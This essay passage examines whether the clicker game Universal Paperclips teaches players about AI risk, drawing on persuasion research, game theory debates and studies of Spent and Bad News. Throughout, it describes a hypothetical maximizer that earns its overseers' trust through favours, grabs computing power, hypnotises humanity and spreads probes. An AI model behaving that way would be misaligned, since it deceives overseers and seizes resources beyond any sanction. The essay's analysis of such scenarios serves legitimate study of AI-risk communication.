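### An easy image to dismiss

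The paperclip maximizer put people off before it became a game, and it still does. One newcomer to AI safety, who first read about paperclips and a runaway intelligence explosion, recalled deciding that the idea was stupid and not worth more thought. The newcomer reconsidered after reading an argument that relied only on computers being fast, having large memories and planning well. The original story had failed more because it required believing too much at once than because paperclips were funny.

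The psychologist Steven Pinker has used the paperclip image as shorthand for fears he considers fanciful. In a letter printed in *A response from Steve Pinker to Salon's hit piece on Enlightenment Now* (Why Evolution Is True, 2019), he contrasts "AI turning us into paper clips" with threats he does worry about, such as climate change and nuclear war. The contrast works partly because paperclips sound silly next to nuclear war.

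Pinker also has an argument that would apply even if the AI had a more dignified goal than making paperclips. In *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, he calls such scenarios "self-refuting". They require people who are clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. They also require an AI that can rewire brains but misunderstands what its makers meant. He makes the same objection to an AI that floods a town while maintaining the water level behind a dam, and to one that drugs everybody to maximize happiness.

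His point about the AI's blunders doesn't apply to Bostrom's machine, which could understand exactly what people wanted and still prefer paperclips. Yudkowsky told Wired that humans and the machine have "a genuine disagreement on values". The point about testing is harder to answer from the game, because nobody in it tests anything.

Familiarity can also make an image less menacing. *Toward a Working Definition of Paperclip-Punk*, in a newsletter from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, names a style of digital design after Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that kills everyone.

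A more frightening depiction could also lead people to dismiss the danger. skluug, a pseudonymous forum writer, quotes a podcast guest who thought that films about robots with guns had damaged work on AI risk, because people find them ridiculous. skluug would rather admit that the danger sounds fake and then insist that it is real. Lantz's game conveys very well how fake the danger sounds but leaves out any insistence that it is real.

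### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed AI risk, has partly dropped the paperclip image. Its reference article is now called *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")*. A revision history on the Alignment Forum, a related site, shows editors replacing "paperclips" with "paperclip-shaped-molecular-squiggles". Even the 2019 post about Lantz's game now has the squiggle label.

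The article says the new name is meant to prevent a misreading, not that paperclips were too funny. Many readers thought the story was about people who told an AI to make paperclips and got too many. Yudkowsky has since said that he had in mind an AI whose makers wanted something else, and which ended up with a goal that looks random to humans. "Squiggle" is, if anything, a sillier word than "paperclip". The old name also remains in use, as Yudkowsky and other editors keep a separate article called *Paperclip maximizer*, last updated in October 2025.

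Still, the comedy may have helped the mistake spread. *The flaw in the paperclip maximizer thought experiment*, another forum post, retells the popular version, in which John asks his AI, Mary, for as many paperclips as she can get, and she ends up turning the Eiffel Tower into paperclips. The post complains that Mary sounds like an evil genie who would have behaved if John had worded his request better. A wish granted too literally is an old comic plot, and people who retell the story for a laugh will naturally give it that shape. McDonald warns in *Alternative Thought Experiments for AI Safety* that such stories can mislead people, especially those who are new to the subject or sceptical of it.

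### What a worthless goal is good for

Defenders of the paperclip example argue that the goal has to be trivial. According to LessWrong, paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning a war. Readers therefore can't mistake the result for a noble project that went too far. If a brilliant planner could want only paperclips, then intelligence doesn't guarantee worthwhile goals, as the orthogonality thesis holds.

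On this view, the player's laughter is part of the lesson. LessWrong concedes that turning the universe into paperclips looks more like "super-stupidity" than superintelligence. It would be stupid for humans, who would lose life, love and variety, but the machine values none of these. A player who laughs and wonders how something so clever could be so stupid is asking the question the orthogonality thesis answers, though the player can leave the game without learning that answer.

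A serious goal might have conveyed the point better, depending on what the point is. LessWrong lists several alternatives, and readers could explain each one away in a different way.

| Goal | What the machine might do | How a reader might explain it away |
|---|---|---|
| Making paperclips | Turn all matter into paperclips | Nobody would build such a machine. |
| Eliminating cancer | Kill everyone who could get it | Somebody worded the request badly. |
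| Settling the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem in mathematics | Turn all available matter into computers | It would stop once it had a proof. |
| Increasing the number of smiles | Reshape faces, or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones | It misunderstood happiness. |

Curing cancer is the better choice for showing that a project people would really start could end in disaster. It is worse for showing orthogonality, because the reader approves of the goal and may decide that the machine meant well but was careless. A player who was curing cancer might even feel justified in releasing the drones.

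Neither paperclips nor vaccines would be enough alone to teach instrumental convergence, because players need to see different goals lead to the same means. Lantz could have let players who finished the game start again with vaccines, under the same equations, and find themselves wanting the same processors and drones, which would probably have made the paperclips seem less funny in hindsight.

### How well jokes persuade

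Psychologists have studied whether people take a message less seriously when it makes them laugh. In *All Joking Aside*, Nabi, Moyer-Gusé and Byrne (2007) argued that humour has two opposing effects in messages about social issues. People pay close attention to a funny message and argue with it less, but they also discount it as only a joke, so it may not change their minds at the time. It could still influence them later if they remember the content after the urge to discount it has faded. Psychologists call this delayed influence a sleeper effect.

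A player might, for example, laugh at the HypnoDrones and forget about them. Months later, a news story about an AI system acquiring computing power it wasn't supposed to have might seem oddly familiar, and the player might take it more seriously as a result. A questionnaire at the end of the game would not detect this delayed effect.

Researchers have still not settled whether humour helps or hurts persuasion. Walter, Cody and colleagues (2018), in *A Priest, a Rabbi, and a Minister Walk into a Bar*, combined 89 studies because scholars disagreed on the question. *From Punchlines to Punches* (2023) combined 33 studies of political satire, with 7,469 participants, and found no overall advantage for satire. This result counts against any claim that Lantz's jokes made his argument more convincing. But political satire usually has a target the audience already knows, while most of Lantz's players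 had probably never thought about a maximizer.

Differences between players may matter more than the game's average effect. *Understanding the many uses of humor* (University of Miami, 2026) describes how Nick Carcioppolo used surveys and experiments to group people by how open they are to humorous persuasion. If players of clicker games divide in the same way, the game could interest some of them in AI risk and reinforce others' belief that it is nonsense.

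There is reason to expect some jokes to teach, because getting them takes mental work. The Center for Media & Social Impact's *The Laughter Effect* (2016) explains that people must connect what a satirical joke presents with what it is really about. This resembles the enthymeme, in which listeners supply the missing premise. To get the joke about baldness, a player has to see that the cure is a bid for more processors, but the HypnoDrones joke requires no such inference.

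But most of these experiments can't isolate the effect of the humour. In *The Effects of Humor in the Media*, Miczo and Zhao reviewed 47 articles and found that most compared a funny piece of content with an unfunny one. The two pieces could differ in many other ways, such as how clear or interesting they were.

An incremental game would allow a much cleaner test, because a researcher could change the wording without changing the equations. Half the players would see paperclips, a baldness cure and HypnoDrones, while the rest would see steel components, a heart drug and "autonomous enforcement units". The researcher could ask both groups about AI on the day they play and again two months later. If jokes lead players to dismiss the danger, the first group should be less concerned on the first day. If there is also a sleeper effect, the gap should be smaller after two months.

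### Two million players

Even if a joke persuades no better than a serious message, it may reach more people. Social Science Space summarizes research suggesting that humorous campaigns gain reach because people share and talk about them. *Universal Paperclips* had 450,000 players in its first 11 days and later reached two million. It spread without an advertising campaign, through Lantz's announcement on Twitter and people telling each other not to start playing.

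*Project Basilisk*, a more sober game inspired by *Universal Paperclips*, had much more trouble keeping players. The player runs a company racing to build human-level AI and must decide when to cut safety work, ignore warning signs or use data of doubtful origin. Its designer, who first conceived it as a "sermon", reported that nearly two-thirds of players left within five minutes. After a day, fewer than 1 per cent had finished the game, although it takes only about 80 minutes.

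These are the designer's own figures, and they don't show that seriousness drove players away. Lantz was a well-known designer with a finished game, while *Project Basilisk* came out half-finished, had a lot of text and at first lacked a proper tutorial. Nearly half of those who left had clicked around without working out what to do. Players who completed the tutorial added later finished the game four times as often as those who didn't, though they may have been keener to begin with. Players who arrived from sites that favour unusual games also got further than those expecting another *Cookie Clicker*.

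A game's wide reach could make up for a small average effect on its players, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 3 per cent of Lantz's two million players came to take AI risk more seriously and 2 per cent less seriously, a net gain of 20,000 people. A sober game that persuaded 30 per cent of those who finished it, and put nobody off, would need about 67,000 finishers to match that. If only 1 per cent of its players finished, nearly seven million would have to start. But if the percentages for Lantz's game were reversed, it would produce a net loss of 20,000 people, and a larger audience would tend to increase that loss.

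The designer of *Project Basilisk* considered ways to keep more players, such as easing the conflict between safety and speed and turning painful choices into ones where everybody wins, but decided against them because they would have removed what the game was supposed to teach. Lantz faced less of a conflict, because the steady growth that kept people playing his game was also the behaviour he wanted them to think about.

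## The view that players, not rules, make the meaning

Lantz could make players watch a number grow, but he couldn't control whether they connected the growth with AI, with capitalism, or with their own habit of staying up too late. The views discussed so far differ on the effect of *Universal Paperclips*, but they all depend on its rules carrying a message about AI that players receive. Miguel Sicart's *Against Procedurality* (2011) challenges the idea that rules carry a game's message at all.

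### Sicart's argument

Sicart, a game scholar, is responding to Bogost and to designers who share the view that a game's meaning lies in its rules. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If the rules contain the meaning, it exists before anyone plays. Players only set it in motion, and anyone who comes away with a different meaning has played the game wrongly.
2. Play then becomes a means to an end that the designer has chosen. Sicart calls this instrumental play, adapting Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno's criticism of how modern societies use reason. He thinks it makes playing a game resemble work.
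3. Real players don't behave like this. They bring their own values and politics to a game, negotiate its rules, drop some and invent others, as TL Taylor found in her research on players.
4. The meaning of a game therefore comes from what players do with it, and nobody can find its ethics or politics by studying the rules alone.

As evidence, Sicart points to designers who explain their own games. Rod Humble made *The Marriage* to represent a marriage through abstract rules, then published a text saying what the rules meant. Jason Rohrer published a statement about his game *Passage*, even though he said it had many interpretations. Sicart asks why anyone would need the statement if the rules contained the meaning. Even Brenda Romero, who let the players of *Train* decide when to stop, co-wrote an article saying that "the rules of the game are the game". Sicart's question also applies to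 Lantz, who told reporters what players of his game would learn.

Sicart accepts that studying a game's rules is useful, and he doesn't conclude that a game can mean anything. He asks that every analysis of the rules come with an analysis of how people play. He is mainly concerned with multiplayer games, and concedes that play is slightly more predictable when one person is solving puzzles alone.

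*Universal Paperclips* leaves its single player little room for invention. In a later column, Bogost discusses *Flower* and *Journey*, two games in which players can ignore the levels and wander around. Lantz's players can't wander. They can change the order of their upgrades, stop playing, or edit the code as the Wired reporter did, but otherwise they do much the same things. They are free mostly in how they interpret the game. That may still be enough for Sicart's purposes, since *Beyond Procedurality* (2019) argues that a focus on play gives a fuller understanding even of *The Witness*, a puzzle game that suits analysis by rules.

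### How defenders of proceduralism reply

Several defenders say Sicart attacked a position they don't hold. Before Sicart's article appeared, Bogost had written in a Game Developer column that proceduralist games find their expression "primarily in the player's experience" of the mechanics. First Person Scholar's *In Defense of Procedurality* denies that procedural rhetoric ignores players or neglects story and aesthetics. In *An Account of Proceduralist Meaning* (2013), Treanor and Mateas wrote that without interpreters, a process inside a computer is only "abstract causal flows of electrons".

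An online reply, *Sicart's 'Against Procedurality'*, finds a tension in Sicart's argument. He seems to think that rules carry less meaning than proceduralists suppose, yet he also complains that some games leave players no part in making the meaning. If such games exist, rules can sometimes fix a meaning. The reply suggests that his real objection is to preachy games, and points out that films and pamphlets can be preachy too.

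It also gives an older example of persuasion by procedure. Robert Abelson's "Goldwater machine", a program that simulated the 1964 US presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, found a way to blame communists for any event a user described. Users could think this unfair or very funny, but the point would have been hard to miss.

Most games are harder to interpret, so defenders need a way to tell a good reading from a bad one. *Investigating Procedural Expression and Interpretation in Videogames* (Treanor, 2013), a dissertation that Bogost and Humble both examined, proposes two tests. A reading should be comprehensive, meaning it accounts for the obvious facts about the game, and coherent, meaning the person judging it accepts each step. The critic Steven Poole's reading of *Pac-Man* as a game about rampant consumerism fails the first test because it fits the endless eating of dots but doesn't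 explain the ghosts that chase the player, or the larger dots that let the player chase them.

Under the test of coherence, players help make the meaning. Treanor imagines a game in which the player steers a human head into a hamburger, the hamburger disappears, and the player wins. Most people would say it represents a man eating. A vegetarian might not accept that the hamburger is food, and might find the game disgusting. The rules are the same for both, but they interpret the game differently because they start from different beliefs.

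In *On the Maintenance of Meaning*, Zhou, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) doubt that comprehensiveness can settle such disagreements, because every reading selects its evidence. They examine an interpretation of *BurgerTime* that Treanor co-wrote. In this arcade game, a chef assembles giant burgers while eggs, hot dogs and pickles chase him. According to the interpretation, the game is about the craft of cooking, since expert players herd the hostile food together for extra points. That conclusion doesn't explain why the chef loses a life when he touches the food. The interpretation accounts for this rule afterwards, by noting that herding would otherwise take no skill.

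One could defend Poole's reading in the same way. As Zhou and colleagues suggest, the ghosts could stand for a consumer's disgust at consuming, and the larger dots could trigger bouts of self-sabotage. They are right that an inventive reader can make almost any interpretation comprehensive. But nothing about how the ghosts or dots look supports these assumptions. Some readings of a game are still better than others, even if no test identifies a single best one.

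### The parody that people enjoyed

Bogost's *Cow Clicker*, a parody that many people played sincerely, is a good test of the dispute. According to Mullally's *Wasting Time*, players could click a cow every six hours, click their friends' cows, and spend real money on a currency called "mooney" to buy new cow designs or skip the wait. Bogost complained that social games "destroy the time we spend away from them"; a player waiting to click a cow is still partly occupied by the game.

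Ian Bogost's Cow Clicker is a strong example for Sicart's argument. Bogost coined the term "procedural rhetoric" and wrote the game's rules as satire, but many players still treated it as an ordinary pastime.

Yet Bogost's rules were very good at getting people to wait, come back and click, which was the behaviour he was criticizing. To see the satire, players also had to suspect that Facebook games were exploiting them, and someone who enjoyed *FarmVille* had no reason to suspect this. In this case, the rules shaped what players did much more than what they thought about it.

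The same is probably true of *Universal Paperclips*. Everyone who finishes it has released the HypnoDrones, but we can't tell from that what they think the drones represent.

### What players wrote about an endless game

Critics publish unusually elaborate interpretations, so it is useful to know what ordinary players write. In *The End of Capitalism*, Ruffino (2019) studied what they wrote about *AdVenture Capitalist* (2014), an incremental game that never ends and was advertised as the "world's greatest capitalism simulator". The player invests in businesses ranging from lemonade stands to oil companies, then hires managers so that the businesses run by themselves. A player who gives up all the money and starts again gets a bonus that makes the money grow faster.

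Ruffino searched the publisher's forum for words such as "end", "finish" and "beat", and collected about 85 discussions posted between 2014 and 2018. Many players wanted to know what would count as finishing. Some proposed collecting every achievement, but the developer kept adding more. Others competed to see who had the most money. A few described endings they had probably made up, including one in which the game announces that the player has made too much money. One person asked how to stop playing and received instructions for deleting the game from an iPhone. Players also accused the developer of keeping the game endless to sell more upgrades.

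Players rarely criticized capitalism. In January 2015 one player argued that the pointless growth was the game's artistic statement, and that an ending would ruin it unless it melted the planet and killed everyone. Lantz released a game with much the same plot two years later. The player's post got one reply, "Well said. Kudos." Another player wrote at length that the game had shown them how capitalism works in real life, and that the only way to finish was to delete it; the first person to respond asked whether the game had a definitive end.

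These players did much of what Sicart describes. They set their own goals, argued over the rules for winning and invented endings. But they needed to do so because the developer had written a game without an ending, so even their inventions responded to its rules. *Universal Paperclips* does have an ending, so its players have less reason to invent one.

The study is discouraging for anyone who hopes that playing will prompt reflection. Players of *AdVenture Capitalist* seldom wrote about capitalism despite the game's title, so players of a game about AI may seldom think about AI risk. However, Ruffino was looking for exceptional comments and gives no percentages. People also visit a game's forum to talk about the game, and may discuss politics elsewhere. Ruffino finds no satire in *AdVenture Capitalist*, but thinks that *Universal Paperclips* suggests a political critique by showing growth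 run into material limits.

Wordshore's MetaFilter thread on *Universal Paperclips* shows a similar pattern on a small scale. Most of the 41 comments are about lost hours, playing tips or other clicker games. One person found a clever argument about careless AI in the game: if people will destroy a universe to make a number go up, a naive AI might do the same. Another saw a metaphor for American crony capitalism, and a third had always taken the game for a commentary on bitcoin. One commenter was certain that their eleven-year-old son, who had glanced at the soaring numbers and said nothing, now believed his parent was very successful in business.

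### Accumulation, desire and other games

Professional critics disagree about the game too. Rhizome's critic calls Bostrom's thought experiment "a horror story about accumulation" and complains that Bostrom criticizes the race to build AI but not the economic system that produced it. Players of Lantz's game have to learn to care more about paperclips than about money, but in this critic's view they are still just generating numbers and turning the universe into a private factory.

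The reviewer in Vice also sees a satire of greed in the genre, but thinks *Universal Paperclips* is mainly about desire. The more probes the player builds, the more of them drift, so pursuing the goal creates opposition to it. Pursuing it far enough also uses up everything that made the pursuit possible. The reviewer concludes that all goals defeat themselves in this way. That is too strong, since someone who wants to finish a crossword can finish it.

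The same essay describes *Universal Paperclips* as a game about games. Artists have long objected to how much time players spend optimizing, and the studio Tale of Tales once declared that "gaming stands in the way of playing". Lantz joins this protest by the opposite method, letting players optimize until nothing is left.

Treanor's first test can help compare these readings. The table shows how each might explain four of the game's main features.

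| Feature | A game about AI | A game about capitalism | A game about desire | A game about games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours earn Trust | A machine wins over its overseers | A company placates the people who should restrain it | No obvious role | A lock on the next upgrade |
| Money disappears after stage one | Money was only a means | Hard to explain, because growth continues without profit or customers | The player moves on to wanting something else | A new currency keeps the player interested |
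| Probes drift | The machine loses control of its copies | Expansion creates rivals | Pursuing a goal creates obstacles to it | The last stage needs an enemy |
| The machine dismantles itself | Self-preservation was only a means | Hard to explain, because capital is supposed to keep growing | A goal consumes whoever pursues it | The player loses the interface piece by piece |

The AI reading explains all four features most easily, while the capitalist reading has trouble with two. Its defenders could still repair it in the way Zhou and colleagues describe, perhaps by comparing the dismantling to asset stripping, in which owners break up a company and sell the parts.

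### A company and a maximizer

The capitalist reading and the AI reading can both be right. In 2017, the year Lantz released the game, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang published an essay comparing the AI that people fear with corporations. Both can be optimizers with a narrow measure of success. A company that looks only at profit may poison a river because clean water doesn't appear in its accounts, and a paperclip maximizer would take the river apart because it counts only paperclips.

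Instrumental convergence also applies to companies. A cigarette company and an insulin company will both want capital, market share and friendly regulators. A player who sees only a satire of corporations could therefore learn, without ever thinking about AI, how different goals lead to the same subgoals. A player who sees both the satire and the AI has an advantage, because the game shows only one goal and companies provide examples of others.

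A company, however, makes paperclips for profit, while Lantz's machine earns money so that it can make more paperclips, and abandons money once it has a better way to expand. Companies also consist of people and depend on workers, customers and courts, any of which can obstruct them. The machine needs none of these after it releases the HypnoDrones. Someone who worries only about companies might be satisfied with better laws and different incentives. With a maximizer, people would also have to work out how to give it a goal they could live with, and they might have to do so before it became too powerful to correct.

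The two readings conflict when someone uses one to dismiss the other. Rhizome's critic comes close to doing this when he or she calls a takeover by a single AI a remote possibility and guesses that a sufficiently advanced machine would keep humans as a useful resource. But the critic also says that an AI developed by ruthless monopolists could destroy the world for its own narrow ends. In that scenario, the economic system helps produce the dangerous machine, and both readings are right.

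### How far the theme narrows the choice

A defender of the AI reading can reply that players don't interpret rules in isolation. Treanor uses *Kaboom!*, an old Activision game about catching falling bombs, to illustrate how much the theme matters. He keeps the mechanics and changes the pictures. In one version Democrats protect citizens from guns, and in another Jesus sacrifices himself to protect people from the devil's sins. The rules are compatible with all these meanings, and the pictures determine which one applies.

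*Universal Paperclips* has hardly any pictures, but its words limit interpretation in a similar way. Processors, memory, Trust and value drift all fit a story about AI, and the rules attached to them mostly behave as the names suggest. This close fit makes many other readings implausible. The bitcoin reading, for instance, accounts for a pointless product that uses up ever more computing power, but not for the supervisors or the probes. Its author could answer that Trust represents investors' confidence and that the Drifters are people who split off to start a rival currency, but each answer needs another assumption that the words on the screen don't support.

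The fit is a good reason to say that *Universal Paperclips* is about AI, but a much weaker reason to say that players learn about AI from it, because they may prefer another interpretation or never look for one. The same problem affects the claims that the game breeds sympathy for AI, makes disaster seem inevitable or turns the danger into a joke. A player who thinks the game is about capitalism can't learn any of these things about AI from it unless they later make the connection.

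Anyone who claims that the game teaches one thing should therefore ask players what it was about before mentioning AI, and also ask what they had read beforehand. Players who already know Bostrom's argument have the premise they need to understand the game, unlike the *Cow Clicker* players who missed the satire. If only they mention AI, the game has illustrated an argument they knew rather than taught them a new one.

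## What experiments with other games show about changing beliefs

Nobody seems to have studied these questions in an experiment with players of *Universal Paperclips*. A search found no studies that measured beliefs about AI before and after any game about AI risk, though it may have missed some. The closest was *"GenAI Defaults to Bias!"* (2025), which tested a party game about how generative AI tends to behave. Thirty people, mostly friends, played online for an hour in groups of three. The researchers graded each player's understanding of the technology before and after the game as accurate, flawed or absent. The game could teach players that an image generator tends to produce biased pictures, but that wouldn't explain why a machine might try to acquire more processors.

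In the AI risk game *Intelligence Rising*, which academics have been refining since 2019, players act as government leaders and company executives while advanced AI develops, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025). No one plays the AI. Gruetzemacher and Avin (2024) used the game to draw lessons about strategy for policymakers and researchers. *A browser game about AI safety* introduces a game, made by a fan of *Universal Paperclips*, whose interface starts misbehaving as the player's AI grows more powerful. The maker wanted misaligned AI to feel "real and a little unsettling", but that aim isn't evidence that players felt this way.

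*Students asked to defend AGI danger update in favor of AGI* reports an informal survey of students who, like Bogost's players, had to supply the argument themselves. Their university teacher spent three sessions with each of two classes, getting them to come up with reasons why advanced AI might kill everyone. Afterwards, the students expected AI to have a larger and worse impact than they had expected before. But both classes took the sessions, so there was no comparison group, and the students may have guessed what their teacher wanted to hear. The survey that Kestin and Soares gave their Harvard audience has similar problems. Better-designed experiments have used games on other subjects.

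### How far games move attitudes

On average, games slightly change what players think about the subjects they depict. Kolek, Ropovik and colleagues (2023) combined studies of narrative games in the meta-analysis *Video Games and Attitude Change*. The average effect on explicit attitudes, which people report when asked, was 0.24 standard deviations, based on 101 results. The average effect on implicit attitudes, which researchers infer indirectly, was 0.36 standard deviations, based on only 18 results.

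If two groups differ by 0.24 standard deviations and their scores follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group will outscore a random member of the lower one about 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no difference. *Universal Paperclips* might have a larger or smaller effect than this average, since players learn its story mainly through prices and labels.

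Some effects last after people stop playing. In *Can video games change attitudes towards history*, Kolek, Šisler and colleagues tested a game about the expulsion of Germans from Czechoslovakia after the Second World War. Compared with a control group, players became more critical of the expulsion, by 0.53 standard deviations on a specific measure and 0.34 on a general one. In a later test, the specific effect was still 0.44, but the general effect had fallen to 0.16 and was no longer statistically significant. If a game about AI works the same way, players might remain wary of an AI that makes paperclips after their broader worries about AI had faded.

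### Playing poverty and watching it

A player who makes all the decisions may also draw the wrong conclusion from them. In *Spent*, a browser game from 2011, the player is an unemployed single parent who has $1,000 and must get through 30 days. If the car breaks down, the player can save money by taking the bus, but may then lose the job for arriving late too often. The advertising agency that made the game wanted to create empathy for poor people. In *Playing below the poverty line*, Roussos and Dovidio (2016) suspected that it might also make poverty seem controllable, because players see the results of their own choices.

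They randomly assigned 227 online workers to play *Spent*, watch a recording of someone else playing it, or play a game about preparing for natural disasters. These were the average scores afterwards:

| Measure | Disaster game | Played *Spent* | Watched *Spent* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sympathetic feelings (1–5) | 2.49 | 2.98 | 3.46 |
| Belief that poverty is controllable (1–6) | 3.18 | 3.03 | 2.85 |
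| Warmth towards poor people (1–50) | 32.5 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Support for policies against poverty (1–6) | 4.23 | 4.39 | 4.72 |

Compared with the disaster game, watching *Spent* significantly changed all four measures, while playing it raised only sympathetic feelings. Players felt more in control of events in the game than watchers did, but the feared backfire didn't happen, since players didn't see real poverty as more controllable than the control group did. However, only watching reduced the belief that poverty is controllable.

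The table is only weak evidence that watching works better than playing. Roussos and Dovidio report a direct comparison between players and watchers for just one of the four measures, sympathetic feelings, and that difference narrowly missed significance ($p = 0.057$). The other differences between the two groups could be due to chance.

In a second experiment, 47 undergraduates played either *Spent* or a game about recycling. Among students who believed less in meritocracy, those who played *Spent* blamed poor people more for their poverty, by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, and felt less warmly towards them. The game had no significant effect on students who believed more strongly in meritocracy. Roussos and Dovidio write in their general discussion that playing led participants to see poverty as controllable. This claim is too strong, because they found this only for some students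 in a small sample, and their questionnaire about meritocracy wasn't very reliable. In a later experiment, people who played *Spent* supported policies to help the poor more than a control group did, but were less likely to sign a petition for a higher minimum wage.

The worry about control still applies to *Universal Paperclips*. A player who releases the HypnoDrones could conclude that humanity died because of that choice, and that a kinder machine would have chosen differently. This would miss the point of instrumental convergence. Someone who watched recordings of several players might notice more easily that they all bought the same upgrades.

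### Learning by doing the wrong thing

The closest parallel to playing a dangerous AI is probably *Bad News*, in which the player spreads misinformation to learn to recognize it. The player tries to attract followers without losing all credibility, and earns a badge for each of six techniques, such as impersonating someone or inventing a conspiracy theory. A game takes about 15 minutes. It is based on inoculation theory, the idea that a weak dose of a misleading argument helps people resist a stronger one later.

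Roozenbeek and van der Linden first evaluated the game in 2019 by inviting players to take a survey inside it. More than 14,000 people rated the reliability of the same five headlines before and after playing. The researchers had made up three of them, and the other two were true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023), in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*, report that ratings of each fake headline fell by at least 0.30 standard deviations, while ratings of the true ones changed by no more than 0.04. Players therefore seemed to have learned to distrust fake headlines but not true ones.

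However, the survey had no control group and used only five headlines. In *Good News about Bad News*, Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2020) addressed both problems by randomly assigning about 200 people to play *Bad News* or *Tetris* and showing them 18 fake headlines. Ratings of these headlines fell further among those who played *Bad News*.

### More discerning or only more suspicious

Ratings of fake headlines could fall because the game made people better at spotting fakes, or because it made them distrust everything they read. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford explains how to separate these possibilities using signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions. It measures how well people can tell two kinds of things apart, called discrimination, and how far they lean towards one answer, called response bias.

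A hypothetical player reads ten true headlines and ten fake ones. Before the game, the player believes eight of the true headlines and four of the fakes. Afterwards, the player believes six of the true ones and two of the fakes. A researcher who looked only at the fakes would see an improvement, because the player now rejects eight of them instead of six. But the player also rejects two more true headlines, so gets 14 out of 20 right both times.

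Modirrousta-Galian and Higham measure the lean with an index that runs from −1, for someone who believes everything, to +1, for someone who believes nothing. If $H$ is the share of true headlines a person believes and $F$ is the share of fakes, the index is

$$B''_D = \frac{(1-H)(1-F) - HF}{(1-H)(1-F) + HF}.$$

For the imaginary player, $H$ falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and $F$ from 0.4 to 0.2, so the index rises from −0.45 to +0.45. The player has become much more suspicious but no more discerning.

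They measure discrimination with the area under a curve (AUC), which is the chance that a person rates a random true headline as more reliable than a random fake one, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. They applied both measures to data from five earlier papers. Here are the results for the two experiments described above:

| Group | People | AUC, before and after | Suspicion index, before and after |
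|---|---:|---:|---:|
| *Bad News*, 2019 survey | 13,564 | 0.88, 0.91 | −0.09, 0.04 |
| *Bad News*, Basol and colleagues | 96 | 0.73, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.24 |
| *Tetris*, Basol and colleagues | 102 | 0.70, 0.71 | 0.03, 0.07 |

Players in the 2019 survey became slightly more discerning, by 0.17 standard deviations, but their suspicion rose by 0.40. Even the small gain may have come from the choice of headlines. The true ones said that President Trump wanted a border wall and that Britain would leave the European Union. Nearly everyone had already heard this, so players who had become suspicious of all news would probably still believe it. The fake ones included a story about a delay to *Game of Thrones*, which readers could not easily check from memory.

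Basol and colleagues used less familiar true headlines, such as one about low television ratings for the Super Bowl, but left them out of their published analysis. When Modirrousta-Galian and Higham included them, they found that *Bad News* players had become more suspicious but not significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones.

Most of the other data showed a similar pattern. One exception was *Go Viral!*, a five-minute game about COVID-19 misinformation. In one experiment, its players became significantly better at telling true headlines from fake ones, but so did people who had played *Tetris*. Without that control group, the game would have seemed to cause an improvement that people could make by seeing the headlines again.

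### The dispute since 2023

The game's developers already knew that it could affect trust in real news. In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) reported that in one experiment players rated real news as slightly less reliable. In another experiment, ratings fell for one set of real headlines and rose for another. They still concluded that players got better at telling manipulative from non-manipulative content, mainly because they trusted misinformation less.

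In *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023), four teams of psychology students repeated Basol and colleagues' experiment with a larger number of true tweets. All four teams found that belief in false tweets fell after the game. But belief in true tweets fell by the same amount or almost the same, and participants didn't get better at telling true tweets from false ones.

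The best result for *Bad News* had come from an experiment by Iyengar and colleagues, in which 1,002 people in India improved at telling real headlines from fake ones by 0.45 standard deviations. Everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and a different set afterwards, so the second set may just have been easier. In *Re-examining the bad news game*, Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025) gave the same headlines to 150 Indian participants but showed half of them the sets in reverse order. Participants' ability to tell real headlines from fake ones hardly changed, with an AUC of 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it, and their suspicion did not rise significantly either.

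This doesn't prove that the order of the headlines explains the earlier result. The 74 people who saw them in the original order didn't improve either, so something else must have differed between the experiments. The headlines were also several years older by then. Seabrooke and colleagues chose their sample size to detect an effect of 0.30 standard deviations, so they could easily have missed a much smaller one.

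Van der Linden and his co-authors replied with a much larger analysis, *A signal detection theory meta-analysis of psychological inoculation* (2026), which covered 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. They found that both games and videos improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

Both sides now use the same theory, and their findings about discrimination may conflict less than they seem to. In Modirrousta-Galian and Higham's reanalysis, average discrimination never fell in a group that had played one of the games, and usually rose a little. An experiment with fifty or a hundred players is too small to distinguish such a rise from chance, but a combined analysis might be able to. The findings about suspicion are harder to reconcile, because suspicion rose clearly in many of the separate experiments but not in the combined analysis. Neither side is neutral,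 since van der Linden helped develop *Bad News* and the Southampton researchers have promoted a different kind of training. For now, it seems likely that *Bad News* improves discernment slightly at best, and may make some players trust real news less.

A game about AI could have the same problem. A player who correctly predicts that a sand-counting machine would try to get more computers may understand why, or may now expect every AI to seize whatever it can. To tell which, a researcher would also have to ask about machines that have no reason to expand, such as the clip maker with only 90 seconds to work, and these would serve the same purpose as the true headlines.

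Seabrooke and colleagues suggest that *Bad News* may fail to improve discrimination because it teaches players about misinformation but little about how to recognize accurate news. *Universal Paperclips* is just as one-sided, since players never meet an agent that has good reason to stop. In some experiments, adding exercises with feedback after *Bad News* has helped players tell true news from fake, although Seabrooke and colleagues consider the gains negligible. An AI game could add a similar exercise in which players predict what several different machines would do and then see the answers explained.

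### What carries over to playing an AI

These experiments suggest that one session with a game is unlikely to greatly change anyone's views about AI. They also show that playing a wrongdoer can make people more wary of the wrongdoing, so playing a role doesn't necessarily make it more attractive. But *Bad News* helps its players a great deal by naming each technique and awarding a badge for using it. *Universal Paperclips* never explains that buying a processor is a form of cognitive enhancement, so its players may learn less that they can put into words, even if they play for much longer.

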